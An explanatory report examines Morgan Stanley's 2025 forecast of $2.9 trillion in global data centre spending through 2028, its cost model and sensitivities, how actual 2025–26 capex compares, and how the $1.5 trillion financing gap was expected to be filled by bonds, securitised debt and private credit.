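# Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast of $2.9 trillion in data centre spending through 2028

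## How Morgan Stanley calculated $2.9 trillion

In July 2025 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 through 2028, most of it for artificial intelligence. A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that process and store data, and the networking, cooling and backup power equipment they need. The forecast appeared in *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025), a research report for investors dated 16 July.

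Nearly all of this money is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips, rather than on wages or electricity. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. (Patkar and colleagues also use the word for Oracle.) Hyperscaler capex had risen from about $125bn to about $200bn a year by 2024, and the companies planned to spend more than $300bn in 2025. The bank expected total data centre spending, by hyperscalers and others, to reach $920bn in 2028. For comparison, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, spent about $950bn on capex of every kind in 2024.

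Patkar and colleagues expected hyperscalers to pay $1.4 trillion of the total from their own cash flow, leaving a $1.5 trillion financing gap for outside lenders and investors to fill.

### Who made the forecast, and what it covers

Eight Morgan Stanley analysts signed the report, and most of them work on debt. Vishwas Patkar runs the bank's US credit strategy, and Lindsay Tyler analyses the bonds of technology, media and telecoms companies. They mainly examined where the money would come from. The $2.9 trillion figure came from Stephen Byrd, another of the eight, who heads the bank's thematic research. Patkar credited Byrd's work three weeks later in a podcast, *How Credit Markets Could Finance AI’s Trillion Dollar Gap* (Tirupattur and Patkar, 2025), and Tyler did the same the following March on a conference panel, *AI’s $3 Trillion Question* (Weaver, Byrd and colleagues, 2026). People at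 the bank often round the forecast up to $3 trillion, as in that title.

Morgan Stanley's forecast is written for investors. According to its disclosures, the bank also does, and seeks, business with the companies its analysts cover, including lending, investment banking and trading in their debt. The analysts' pay does not depend on particular deals, but it does depend partly on the firm's profits, including profits from capital markets. Because the bank earns money when companies borrow, it has an interest in forecasting that they will need to borrow a lot, which is a good reason to check its figures. The report includes enough of its inputs for an outsider to redo a fair part of the calculations.

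The forecast divides spending into "construction" and "hardware". Construction includes networking equipment and cabling as well as land, the building and its mechanical fit-out, and cooling. Hardware means chips and the servers that hold them. Both categories cover data centres worldwide, including those for ordinary cloud and corporate computing as well as AI.

The total excludes electricity supply. Patkar and colleagues give only a rough figure for the extra power infrastructure, $300bn or more. *Who Will Fund AI's $3 Trillion Ask?* (Sheets, 2025), a podcast by the bank's head of corporate credit research, also describes the sum as the cost of the data centres and their hardware alone. Replacement chips for existing sites seem to be excluded too, because the model prices only newly added capacity. That could become a large omission, since Patkar and colleagues give chips a useful life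 of perhaps four to eight years.

### From chips to electricity to dollars

The model is based on capacity, the electrical power a data centre can use, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, each equal to 1,000 MW). A conventional data centre might have 10 to 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. A large AI site can have 100 MW or more and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households.

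The calculation starts with a forecast of how much power data centres will need. Byrd, Duverce and colleagues published an earlier version of the AI part of this forecast in *Powering GenAI* (January 2024). They started with the AI chip sales forecast by the bank's semiconductor analysts and grouped the chips into servers of four or eight. They multiplied the number of servers by the maximum power a server can draw and by a utilisation rate, 60% in their main case. They added about 10% for data storage, then scaled the result up to cover cooling, lighting and other overheads. They also assumed that only half the servers shipped in a given year would be running that year.

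Morgan Stanley's AI power forecast, at least in its 2024 form, is therefore a forecast of chip sales converted into units of power. The calculation does not start from customer demand for AI. The bank forecasts AI revenue separately.

The estimates had also changed a lot by July 2025. The 2024 version estimated that AI used less than 15 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2023, while Patkar and colleagues give 29 TWh for the same year. The estimate for 2028 should have wide error bars, since the estimate for a past year roughly doubled in eighteen months.

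From that base, Patkar and colleagues have AI's electricity use rising to 686 TWh in 2028. Adding conventional computing takes all data centres from 370 TWh in 2023 to 1,235 TWh in 2028. In terms of capacity, that is a rise from 56 GW to 188 GW. The two sets of figures fit together if data centres draw, on average, about 75% of their full capacity around the clock. (Sheets spoke of capacity growing sixfold over the next five years, which does not match the 3.4-fold rise here, though the period is not quite the same.)

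The rest is multiplication. For each year:

*spending = MW of new capacity × (construction cost per MW + hardware cost per MW)*

Morgan Stanley uses average construction costs of roughly $8m per MW in the Asia-Pacific region, $11m in the United States, $12m in Europe and $10m elsewhere. AI sites cost more to build than conventional ones, at $12m per MW against $10m in the US. The gap is larger for hardware, with AI chips and servers averaging about $16.5m per MW over the four years and conventional ones about $6.5m. The AI hardware figure is based on estimates of the quantity, power draw and price of more than 35 types of chip, from Nvidia's graphics processors to other companies' custom designs.

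The construction figure has some outside support. CRA's *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025) uses about $12m per MW as a reasonable capital cost for a hyperscale data centre, which is Morgan Stanley's figure for an American AI site. For hardware, Tyler said in March 2026 that chips make up more than half the cost of a gigawatt site. This fits the model, where hardware is 55% of the total, but Tyler co-wrote the forecast, so the statement is hardly independent support.

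The model assigns the whole cost of a site to the year the site opens. Patkar and colleagues acknowledge that construction takes several years and that some of the spending happens earlier. Companies report capex as they spend it, so the timing of spending in the forecast differs from that in their accounts.

Here is what comes out, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Construction | Hardware | AI | Other computing | Total |
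|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 213 | 280 | 406 | 88 | 493 |
| 2026 | 287 | 377 | 565 | 99 | 664 |
| 2027 | 359 | 453 | 702 | 111 | 813 |
| 2028 | 436 | 484 | 793 | 128 | 920 |
| **2025–28** | **1,296** | **1,594** | **2,465** | **425** | **2,890** |

Total spending can be divided into construction and hardware, or into AI and other computing. Some rows are off by one because of rounding.

AI accounts for 85% of the forecast spending. About 60% of the total falls in 2027 and 2028, the years the analysts knew least about. Spending growth slows every year, from 61% in 2025 (against the bank's estimate of $307bn for 2024) to 13% in 2028, but the American figures show that the analysts did not expect builders to add less capacity.

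### The American AI figures, worked through

Patkar and colleagues give enough detail on the United States to follow the calculation by hand. They forecast that 8,065 MW of new AI capacity will open there in 2025. Construction at $12m per MW costs $97bn, and hardware at about $17.1m per MW costs $138bn. The total of $235bn is a little under half of the global spending they forecast for that year.

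The same steps give the other years:

| Year | New US AI capacity (MW) | Hardware cost per MW ($m) | Construction ($bn) | Hardware ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,334 | 19.2 | 52 | 83 | 135 |
| 2025 | 8,065 | 17.1 | 97 | 138 | 235 |
| 2026 | 11,223 | 16.9 | 135 | 189 | 324 |
| 2027 | 14,355 | 15.9 | 172 | 229 | 401 |
| 2028 | 17,014 | 13.7 | 204 | 233 | 437 |

Conventional data centres add another $243bn over 2025–28, which brings the American total to $1,639bn. (The text of the report has "~$1.7tr" in one place, which is generous rounding.)

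Between 2027 and 2028, the last two rows of the table, new capacity rises by 19% but hardware spending rises by less than 2%, because the price of a megawatt's worth of AI chips falls by $2.3m. Morgan Stanley keeps the cost of construction at $12m per MW throughout. The levelling-off in the global table therefore comes largely from an assumption about chip prices.

### How far the total moves when the inputs move

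Patkar and colleagues write that projecting several years ahead involves "considerable assumptions and admittedly some guesswork". They were discussing how to divide the $2.9 trillion among sources of finance, but the remark applies equally to the cost model. A month later, in *Why Credit Is Core to AI Expansion*, Tirupattur, Patkar and Campbell (2025) told listeners that they were "not too wedded" to the exact sizes of the financing channels, but called the broader view "high conviction".

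The July 2025 report gives a single forecast, with no high or low case. The 2024 power study had both, and its high estimate for 2027 was 50% above the main one. We did the calculations below ourselves, using Morgan Stanley's figures.

Morgan Stanley describes the price of AI hardware as falling "marginally", but it drops 29%, from $19.2m per MW in 2024 to $13.7m in 2028. If the price had stayed at $19.2m, American spending would be about $95bn higher in 2028 alone and about $186bn higher over the four years. If the same prices apply in the rest of the world, the global total would rise by roughly $340bn, to more than $3.2 trillion. This is plausible because chip makers get more computing out of each megawatt with every generation, but they don't have to charge less per megawatt.

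Construction costs matter less. At the model's hardware prices, its spending implies about 118 GW of new capacity worldwide from 2025 to 2028, so an extra $1m per MW would add about $118bn, or 4%, to the forecast. Patkar and colleagues also give a range of $21m to $31m per MW for new AI sites, including hardware. If every AI site cost $21m per MW, the AI part of the forecast would be $1.9 trillion. At $31m per MW it would be $2.8 trillion, compared with the $2.5 trillion they chose. Neither extreme is likely because real sites would be spread across the range, but its width suggests that these costs were not firmly known.

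Timing can raise or lower the total. If every site opened a year late, the four-year total would fall to about $2.3 trillion, with the rest moving into 2029. Power shortages could cause such a delay. The bank forecast a US shortfall of about 45 GW in the July report and about 49 GW in *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*. On the other hand, booking construction costs when a site opens understates spending when the industry is growing this fast. If builders pay for construction a full year before opening, and there is no more building in 2029 than in 2028, they would spend about $1.5 trillion on construction in 2025–28, not $1.3 trillion.

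All of these are small next to the power forecast. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, after growth of 12% a year. That implies roughly 370 TWh in 2023, which matches Morgan Stanley's figure. The IEA's central case in 2025 was that use would reach 945 TWh in 2030. Its update a year later, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, barely changed that, with 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. Growth at a constant rate between those two points gives about 725 TWh in 2028. Morgan Stanley forecasts 1,235 TWh for that year, or 70% more. Even the IEA's highest 2025 scenario does not pass 1,700 TWh until 2035.

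If Morgan Stanley's model used the IEA's projection, with the same 75% load and average cost of about $25m per MW, the total would be roughly $1.2 trillion instead of $2.9 trillion.

That number is too crude to treat as a rival forecast. The IEA counts the electricity that data centres consume, while Morgan Stanley counts the cost of the equipment that companies buy. A site that runs at half capacity costs as much to build as one that runs at full capacity, and higher chip prices raise spending without raising electricity use. Morgan Stanley could therefore be far too high on electricity and still be about right on spending, but only if capex per unit of electricity were much higher than in the model.

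## Spending since 2025 compared with the forecast

Data centre spending is running ahead of Morgan Stanley's forecast. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone expect to spend $720–740bn on capex in 2026, while the July 2025 model forecast $664bn for the whole world that year. It is harder to work out how far ahead spending is, because nobody publishes a series that measures quite the same thing as the model.

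### Three ways of counting

Company accounts are the most reliable source, but their capex figures include warehouses and offices as well as data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' quarterly reports. Amazon spent $78.7bn in the third quarter of 2026, including $51.1bn on its cloud business, AWS. Much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. The accounts also leave out a lot of spending that the model includes, such as spending by Chinese cloud companies and by developers who build sites to rent out.

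The timing also differs, because the model counts a site's whole cost in the year the site opens. Moving construction costs one year earlier, without moving hardware costs, would raise the model's 2026 figure from $664bn to $736bn.

Even one company's figures may not be comparable from year to year. Microsoft now assumes that its data centres last 25 years rather than 15, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Under accounting rules, this means more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent, rather than finance leases, which resemble purchases. Microsoft's capex from July 2026 therefore leaves out some leases it would previously have included.

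The market research firm Dell'Oro uses a third definition, which covers worldwide spending on data centre infrastructure by the ten largest cloud companies, smaller cloud companies, telecoms operators and ordinary businesses. This matches the model's coverage most closely, but Dell'Oro's estimated totals are a good deal higher, so it is safer to compare growth rates than dollar amounts.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

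The model implied that spending would rise by 61% in 2025. The actual rise was 57%, according to Dell’Oro Group's *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (2026). That figure is for the whole world. (The headline of Buckley, in *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*, attaches it to hyperscalers, which is a mistake. Dell'Oro has the four largest American companies up 76%.)

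The forecast was close for 2025, but this isn't very impressive because Morgan Stanley published it in mid-July 2025, when half the year was over and the hyperscalers had already announced their budgets. The first real test is 2026. Morgan Stanley's model implied that spending would grow 35% that year, while in March 2026 Dell'Oro Group expected it to grow more than 50%, to over $1 trillion.

Dell'Oro's announcement does not give a dollar figure for 2025, but growth of 50% to $1 trillion in 2026 would put it at about $670bn, 36% more than the model's $493bn. A like-for-like comparison applies Dell'Oro's growth rates to the bank's own estimate of $307bn for 2024. That gives $482bn for 2025 and $723bn for 2026, a total of about $1.2 trillion, compared with the forecast of $1.16 trillion. On this measure, spending is only 4% ahead of the forecast over the two years, and all of the excess is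 in 2026.

The gap is probably wider by now. In June, Dell'Oro Group raised its 2026 outlook again in *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026), though it still described the total only as more than $1 trillion. It also expected growth to speed up in the second half of the year, when Nvidia's new Rubin chips would start arriving in large numbers.

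### What the largest companies have spent

In 2025 the four largest American companies spent more than $340bn on data centres, according to Buckley, with Amazon spending the most at $125bn. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the asset manager Vanguard, puts total hyperscaler capex at $416bn in 2025, up from $241bn in 2024, but does not name the companies it counts.

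Spending then accelerated. The four companies' capex passed $210bn in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and $515bn over the first nine months. They also raised their plans during the year, as Fitzgerald records (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Company | Third-quarter capex | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
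| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **210** | **640+** | **720–740** |

The four companies need to spend between $205bn and $225bn in the last quarter to reach the October guidance. None has given a dollar figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion together.

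Patkar and colleagues expected hyperscalers to spend almost $1.6 trillion from 2025 to 2028, on data centres and everything else. Adding Vanguard's figure for 2025 to the middle of the 2026 guidance gives about $1.15 trillion by the end of 2026, $450bn short of that total. If the companies keep spending at the rate their guidance implies for the last quarter of 2026, they will pass $1.6 trillion around the start of July 2027. At $1 trillion a year, they will pass it in mid-June. Using Buckley's lower figure for 2025 delays either date by about a month. The companies will therefore probably spend the four-year total in about two and a half years.

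That forecast error is much larger than the 4% in the worldwide comparison, probably because the hyperscalers' share of world spending has grown faster than Morgan Stanley expected. According to Dell'Oro, the four largest companies' spending is growing much faster than everyone else's.

### Morgan Stanley's later forecasts, and its rivals'

Morgan Stanley has raised its spending forecasts substantially since July 2025. In July 2026 it raised its forecasts for five companies by 9% for 2027 and 10% for 2028, to about $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*, a Chinese news report. The five include SpaceX, which the bank did not treat as a hyperscaler in 2025. Morgan Stanley's *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026) forecasts spending of nearly $800bn by the same group in 2026.

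A wider forecast followed in October. It added leases, which do not appear as capex in a company's cash flow statement, and the AI cloud companies (often called neoclouds) that rent out AI chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion*, and 张, in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*, both describe it. The latest version, from 8 November, covers eight companies, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion on AI* (2026). In billions of dollars:

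| Published | What the forecast counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | All data centres worldwide | 664 | 813 | 920 |
| July–August 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | nearly 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| October 2026 | Hyperscalers and AI cloud companies, with leases | 980 | 1,580 | 1,810 |
| November 2026 | Eight companies | – | 1,641 | 1,760 |

These rows have different scopes, so the drop in the 2028 figure between October and November may not reflect a change in outlook. Overall, though, the forecast has clearly risen. Morgan Stanley now expects five companies to spend $3.4 trillion in 2026–28, more than it expected in 2025 that the entire world would spend in 2025–28. The October forecast also has spending roughly doubling in 2026, which implies about $490bn for 2025 and a four-year total of about $4.9 trillion. That is 68% above the original $2.9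 trillion, though it includes some capex unrelated to data centres.

Other forecasters have also raised their forecasts. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) forecasts that annual spending will pass $3 trillion by 2030, nearly double what Dell'Oro had forecast for that year six months earlier. If spending grew steadily to that level from $1 trillion in 2026, the worldwide total for 2025–28 would be about $4.7 trillion on Dell'Oro's definition. Scaling this down by the 36% difference in 2025 gives about $3.5 trillion on Morgan Stanley's definition, 20% above the original forecast.

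*Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports multi-year forecasts from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. Goldman expects $5.3 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, up from $4.5 trillion before companies reported their results for the first quarter of 2026. McKinsey expects nearly $7 trillion for data centres by 2030. Neither is directly comparable with Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion, because both run two years longer and spending in those years is likely to be high. Some of these numbers also go out of date quickly. The article, published in September, cites a Goldman forecast that hyperscalers would spend more than $525bn in 2026, and four of them had spent $515bn by the end of that month.

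The credit rating agencies disagree about spending in 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* that Moody's expects six companies (the usual four plus Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave) to spend about $785bn in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. S&P Global Ratings, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), projects at least $300bn more for 2027. S&P counts SpaceX instead of CoreWeave, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

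Analysts on average expect hyperscaler capex to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat until 2030, according to consensus figures shown by Vanguard. Their forecasts total $3.5 trillion for 2025–28, more than twice the $1.6 trillion that Morgan Stanley first expected from hyperscalers.

### Higher prices or more capacity?

Some of the extra spending covers higher prices for the same equipment. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200bn to about $220bn, and that its finance chief attributed most of the increase to higher memory prices, with no change in what the company planned to build. Dell'Oro also named memory and storage prices as a major cause of growth in 2026, and suspected that some customers were buying early to avoid further price increases.

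The July 2025 model assumed that AI hardware would get cheaper every year, but so far prices seem to have risen. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecasts in July 2026, it cited a rise of about 20% in the cost of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing, 钛媒体 reports. It also cited construction times, which had lengthened to three years. In October the bank's analysts thought that Nvidia's coming Feynman chips could bring in more than $50bn per GW, according to 张. The 2025 model had allowed less than $14bn per GW for all AI chips and servers in 2028.

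Comparing the bank's old and new capacity forecasts gives a rough idea of how much prices matter. In October it expected hyperscalers and AI cloud companies to add 32 GW in 2027 and 39 GW in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. The 2025 model put 55% of AI capacity in the United States, so its American figures imply nearly the same worldwide additions, about 33 GW in 2027 and 39 GW in 2028. But forecast spending for 2027 rose from $813bn to $1.58 trillion, or from about $25bn to $49bn for each GW added.

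Prices may not have doubled, because some of the money spent in 2027 will go on things other than new data centres and, with construction taking three years, more of it will be for sites that open later. But moving the model's construction costs a year earlier raises its 2027 figure by only 9%, so timing alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Capacity must also have gone up somewhat, because the October figures cover only hyperscalers and AI cloud companies. Even with those allowances, a higher cost per GW seems to explain more of the increase than extra GW do.

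Morgan Stanley now expects the world to have 136 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2026 and 316 GW in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). The 2026 figure is 17% higher than the roughly 116 GW implied by the 2025 model. If capacity grows at a steady rate between the two new figures, it would reach 207 GW in 2028, 10% more than the 188 GW in the old forecast. The new figures are for IT capacity, which normally means the power available to the computers and not to the cooling, while the old ones appear to include cooling. If so, the real increase is larger than these percentages.

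### Late sites and missing electricity

Microsoft's accounts show the clearest case of a delay. The company had expected to spend more than $50bn in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2bn. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance from $175bn to $170bn, but it has postponed the spending rather than cancelled it. Some of its GPU computing contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, according to *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (金融界, 2026), and Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster then. IREN, an AI cloud company, has also pushed a revenue target into 2027, according to *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (EconoTimes, 2026).

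Larger delays may follow. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that about 5 GW of American capacity due in 2028 may open in 2029 instead. That is almost a quarter of the 21 GW due to open in the United States in 2028 under the 2025 model. At the model's cost for American AI sites, the delay would move about $128bn, or 4% of the total, out of the forecast period. The companies' recorded spending through 2028 would fall by much less, because they will have paid for a lot of the work before 2029.

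One cause is local politics. In an August 2026 report, Morgan Stanley called community resistance a material risk for developers and found that opposition rises faster than project size, according to Lichtenberg. New York has paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centres for up to a year. In Texas, the governor ordered an audit of data centre projects waiting for a grid connection. The state had more than 474 GW of pending requests, about 90% of them for data centres. Developers cannot intend to build all of that, since it is more than double the capacity Morgan Stanley expected worldwide in 2028.

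Electricity is the other cause. Morgan Stanley's estimate of the American power shortfall fell from 45 GW in July 2025 to 38 GW in August 2026 and 32 GW in October, but these figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that the problem is easing. The 45 GW covered 2025–28 and the 38 GW covered 2026–28, both before counting workarounds such as on-site gas turbines. The 32 GW is what remains after counting possible power from gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026).

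On the 2025 figures, converting bitcoin mines and building next to nuclear plants could have supplied at least 20 GW, leaving a gap of 25 GW or less even before counting gas and fuel cells. A gap of 32 GW after workarounds is therefore larger than the original estimate, and the bank expects it to reach 72 GW in 2029. Developers also need more power than before. The 2025 model had the United States adding 65 GW over four years, while the October estimate of the need through 2028 is 97 GW.

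Stephen Byrd, one of the analysts who signed the July 2025 report, describes these obstacles as a "speed bump rather than a brick wall". He may be right about spending, at least in the short run. According to the bank's October report, hyperscalers can keep buying scarce GPUs before they have the electricity to run them, although EconoTimes notes that customers who can't plug in their hardware might eventually delay or cancel orders. Chips in storage count towards the companies' capex, but the 2025 model would not include them until their data centre opened.

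## How the $1.5 trillion gap was to be filled, and how companies have borrowed since

Morgan Stanley expected several kinds of lenders and investors to fill the financing gap. Large technology companies were to raise part of the money by selling $200bn of bonds by the end of 2028, but they had already sold far more than that by the autumn of 2026.

### Where the $1.5 trillion comes from

The calculation starts with operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in before capex. The bank's equity analysts expected the hyperscalers to generate almost $3 trillion of it from 2025 to 2028. They expected about $1.6 trillion to go on capex and $550bn to shareholders, leaving some $700bn unspent.

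Patkar and colleagues then assumed that the hyperscalers would borrow $200bn of the $1.6 trillion by selling bonds. The other $1.4 trillion would come from cash flow, leaving a gap of $1.5 trillion in the $2.9 trillion total.

The gap therefore partly reflects how the analysts expected the hyperscalers to use their cash. The companies' expected operating cash was about as large as forecast data centre spending worldwide. If they had also put the spare $700bn into data centres, and paid for all their capex in cash, the gap would have been about $600bn. The analysts thought the companies would rather keep that money for acquisitions, bigger payouts to shareholders or a larger reserve.

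Most of the gap is spending by companies other than the hyperscalers. In the forecast, world data centre spending exceeds hyperscaler capex by $1.3 trillion, and the remaining $200bn of the gap is the hyperscalers' own borrowing. The gap could be larger than estimated because not all hyperscaler capex goes on data centres, which leaves less cash for them than it appears, as Patkar and colleagues acknowledge. It could also be smaller, because some of the other companies, such as the large Chinese cloud firms, have cash of their own that the bank's breakdown has no line for.

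### Dividing the gap

The bank divided the $1.5 trillion among four sources:

| Source of money | 2025–28 ($bn) | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 200 | How much large technology companies would be willing to borrow |
| Securitised debt | 150 | The share of new American capacity that developers would finance this way |
| Private credit | 800 | 70% of the remainder |
| Private equity, venture capital, governments, banks | 350 | 30% of the remainder |

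A corporate bond is a loan from investors that a company repays out of its general income. The hyperscalers' bonds are investment grade, meaning that credit rating agencies consider a default unlikely. Patkar and colleagues calculated that Alphabet could take on $227bn of extra debt before risking a lower rating, Amazon $175bn and Microsoft $132bn, a total of $534bn. They forecast only $200bn because they doubted that the companies wanted to borrow the full amount.

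Morgan Stanley also checked that the market could absorb an extra $200bn of bonds. If each of the three companies increased its outstanding bonds to $85bn, about as much as AT&T or Comcast had, that would add roughly $146bn. An extra $200bn would lift technology's share of the American investment-grade bond market from 9.6% to about 12%.

Securitised debt consists of bonds repaid from a pool of rents or loans. The forecast includes two kinds, asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). Developers usually sell them once a data centre is open and its tenants are paying rent, and often use the proceeds to repay construction loans. The bank expected sales of these bonds to rise from $17bn in 2025 to $62bn in 2028. It expected developers to be securitising up to 25% of new American capacity by then. In mid-2025, just under 10% of existing capacity backed such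 bonds.

After bonds and securitised debt, $1.15 trillion of the gap remained. The bank assigned 70% of this to private credit, which is lending by non-bank investors, such as asset managers and insurers, outside the public bond markets. It expected most of that to be asset-based finance, or lending secured on assets or contracted payments such as rent. This resembles securitisation, but asset-backed securities have to meet fairly standard rating-agency requirements. Tirupattur and Patkar explain that asset-based lenders can tailor each deal's terms, so they can lend to a project that has only land and a power connection.

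Tirupattur and Patkar call the $350bn from other sources a "plug". The $800bn from private credit is one too, since it is a remainder multiplied by an assumed ratio. It is also very sensitive to total data centre spending. If that spending were 10% higher and the cash, bond and securitised figures stayed the same, the private credit figure would rise by 25%.

The bank had some evidence for the 70/30 ratio. Lenders often finance 70–80% of a data centre's value. An investment partnership that includes BlackRock and Microsoft planned to use $30bn of equity to support up to $100bn of investment. The bank also thought new equity would be hard to raise, because private equity funds were struggling to sell their older investments.

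The share of debt varies between projects, though. Construction loans covered just over $9bn, or about 63%, of a $15bn venture at a site in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Patkar and colleagues understood that Stargate as a whole would use only 10–20% equity. Applying debt shares of 63% to 90% to the $1.15 trillion gives a range of $720bn to more than $1 trillion.

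A bigger problem with the ratio is that the examples compare debt with equity, while Morgan Stanley uses them to separate private credit from all other funding, including bank loans. JPMorgan lent the first $2.3bn at Abilene. That bank loan helps to justify the 70% for private credit, but under Morgan Stanley's own categories it belongs in the other 30%.

Adding up the categories can also count the same building twice. Suppose a developer borrows $100m from a private lender to build a data centre, then sells $100m of ABS to repay the loan. The developer has raised $200m of debt for $100m of construction. Patkar and colleagues mention that financing can move between forms in this way. Totals for debt issued therefore can't simply be compared with the gap.

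### Why the bank expected leases

Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to prefer the more expensive option. A new investment-grade bond cost about 5% a year in interest, while the rent on a data centre came to 7–10% of its upfront cost. For a $10bn building, that is $500m a year in interest or $700m to $1bn in rent. (The comparison flatters the bond, because the company must eventually repay the $10bn, but it also owns the building.)

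Patkar and colleagues thought companies would pay extra because large debts might hurt their share prices, particularly while investors were unsure whether AI would be profitable. Renting can also be quicker than building, and someone else owns the building if it becomes obsolete. A signed commitment to lease a data centre may not count as debt on the balance sheet until the lease begins. But rating agencies add leases to a company's debt when assessing its credit, so this advantage is partly cosmetic.

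Leasing was already common. Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not begun peaked above $115bn in 2024, and the asset manager Apollo estimated that hyperscalers themselves typically built only 20–45% of the capacity they needed.

The bank did not expect a shortage of lenders. Higher interest rates had helped American life insurers sell many fixed annuities, savings products that pay a set return, and the insurers needed safe, long-term investments to match. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds wanted similar assets. Patkar and colleagues wrote that credit markets had a "too much demand, not enough supply" problem. They put existing asset-based lending by non-banks at $2 trillion, so another $800bn would increase it by 40%. They saw the main danger as a steep fall in interest rates, to well below 3%, which would slow the flow of money to insurers.

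### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

Meta's Louisiana data centre is an example of the leasing the bank had in mind. Meta owns 20% of the project and outside investors own the rest. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of this project and a similar one in Texas at $41bn. Meta has committed to invest 20% of that, about $8bn, which leaves about $33bn for others to provide. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

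In a typical deal of this type, the owners put in some of the money and borrow the rest from investors such as insurers and asset managers. These investors lend because a company with an excellent credit rating has promised to rent the building. Once it opens, the owners use the rent to pay the lenders. The bank's general range for annual rent is 7–10% of upfront cost. On $41bn of data centres, that would be about $3bn to $4bn, though Meta's terms may differ.

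Some tenants also give a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover some of the owners' loss if the building turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount, for example when the tenant leaves. The guarantee makes the loan safer, but it returns to the tenant some of the risk that leasing was supposed to remove.

Under the arrangement, at most about $8bn of the $41bn would appear as Meta's capex, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether even that much will. If the Louisiana site opens when the rent starts in 2029, its cost falls outside Morgan Stanley's 2025–28 spending forecast, even though investors will have provided much of the money before then.

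### Bonds arrived early

Several organisations count AI borrowing, but they include different borrowers. 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录* (2026) reports Bloomberg and Bank of America figures for hyperscalers. 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026) gives a later count of borrowing by five cloud companies, from the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026) also covers data centre developers.

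Broader counts also include other AI-related companies and other types of debt. Ajmera (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's count in *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the latest count, from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

| Borrowers and source | Period | Debt issued ($bn) |
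|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers (Bloomberg) | 2025 | 108 |
| Five largest hyperscalers (Bank of America) | 2025 | 121 |
| Hyperscalers (Bloomberg) | 2026, to mid-August | nearly 220 |
| Five cloud companies (Tianfeng) | 2026, to 8 October | 229 |
| Hyperscalers and data centre developers | 2026, to late October | nearly 368 |
| All AI-related debt (Morgan Stanley) | 2026, to 31 May | nearly 236 |
| Debt for advanced computing (Federal Reserve) | 2026, to October | more than 680 |

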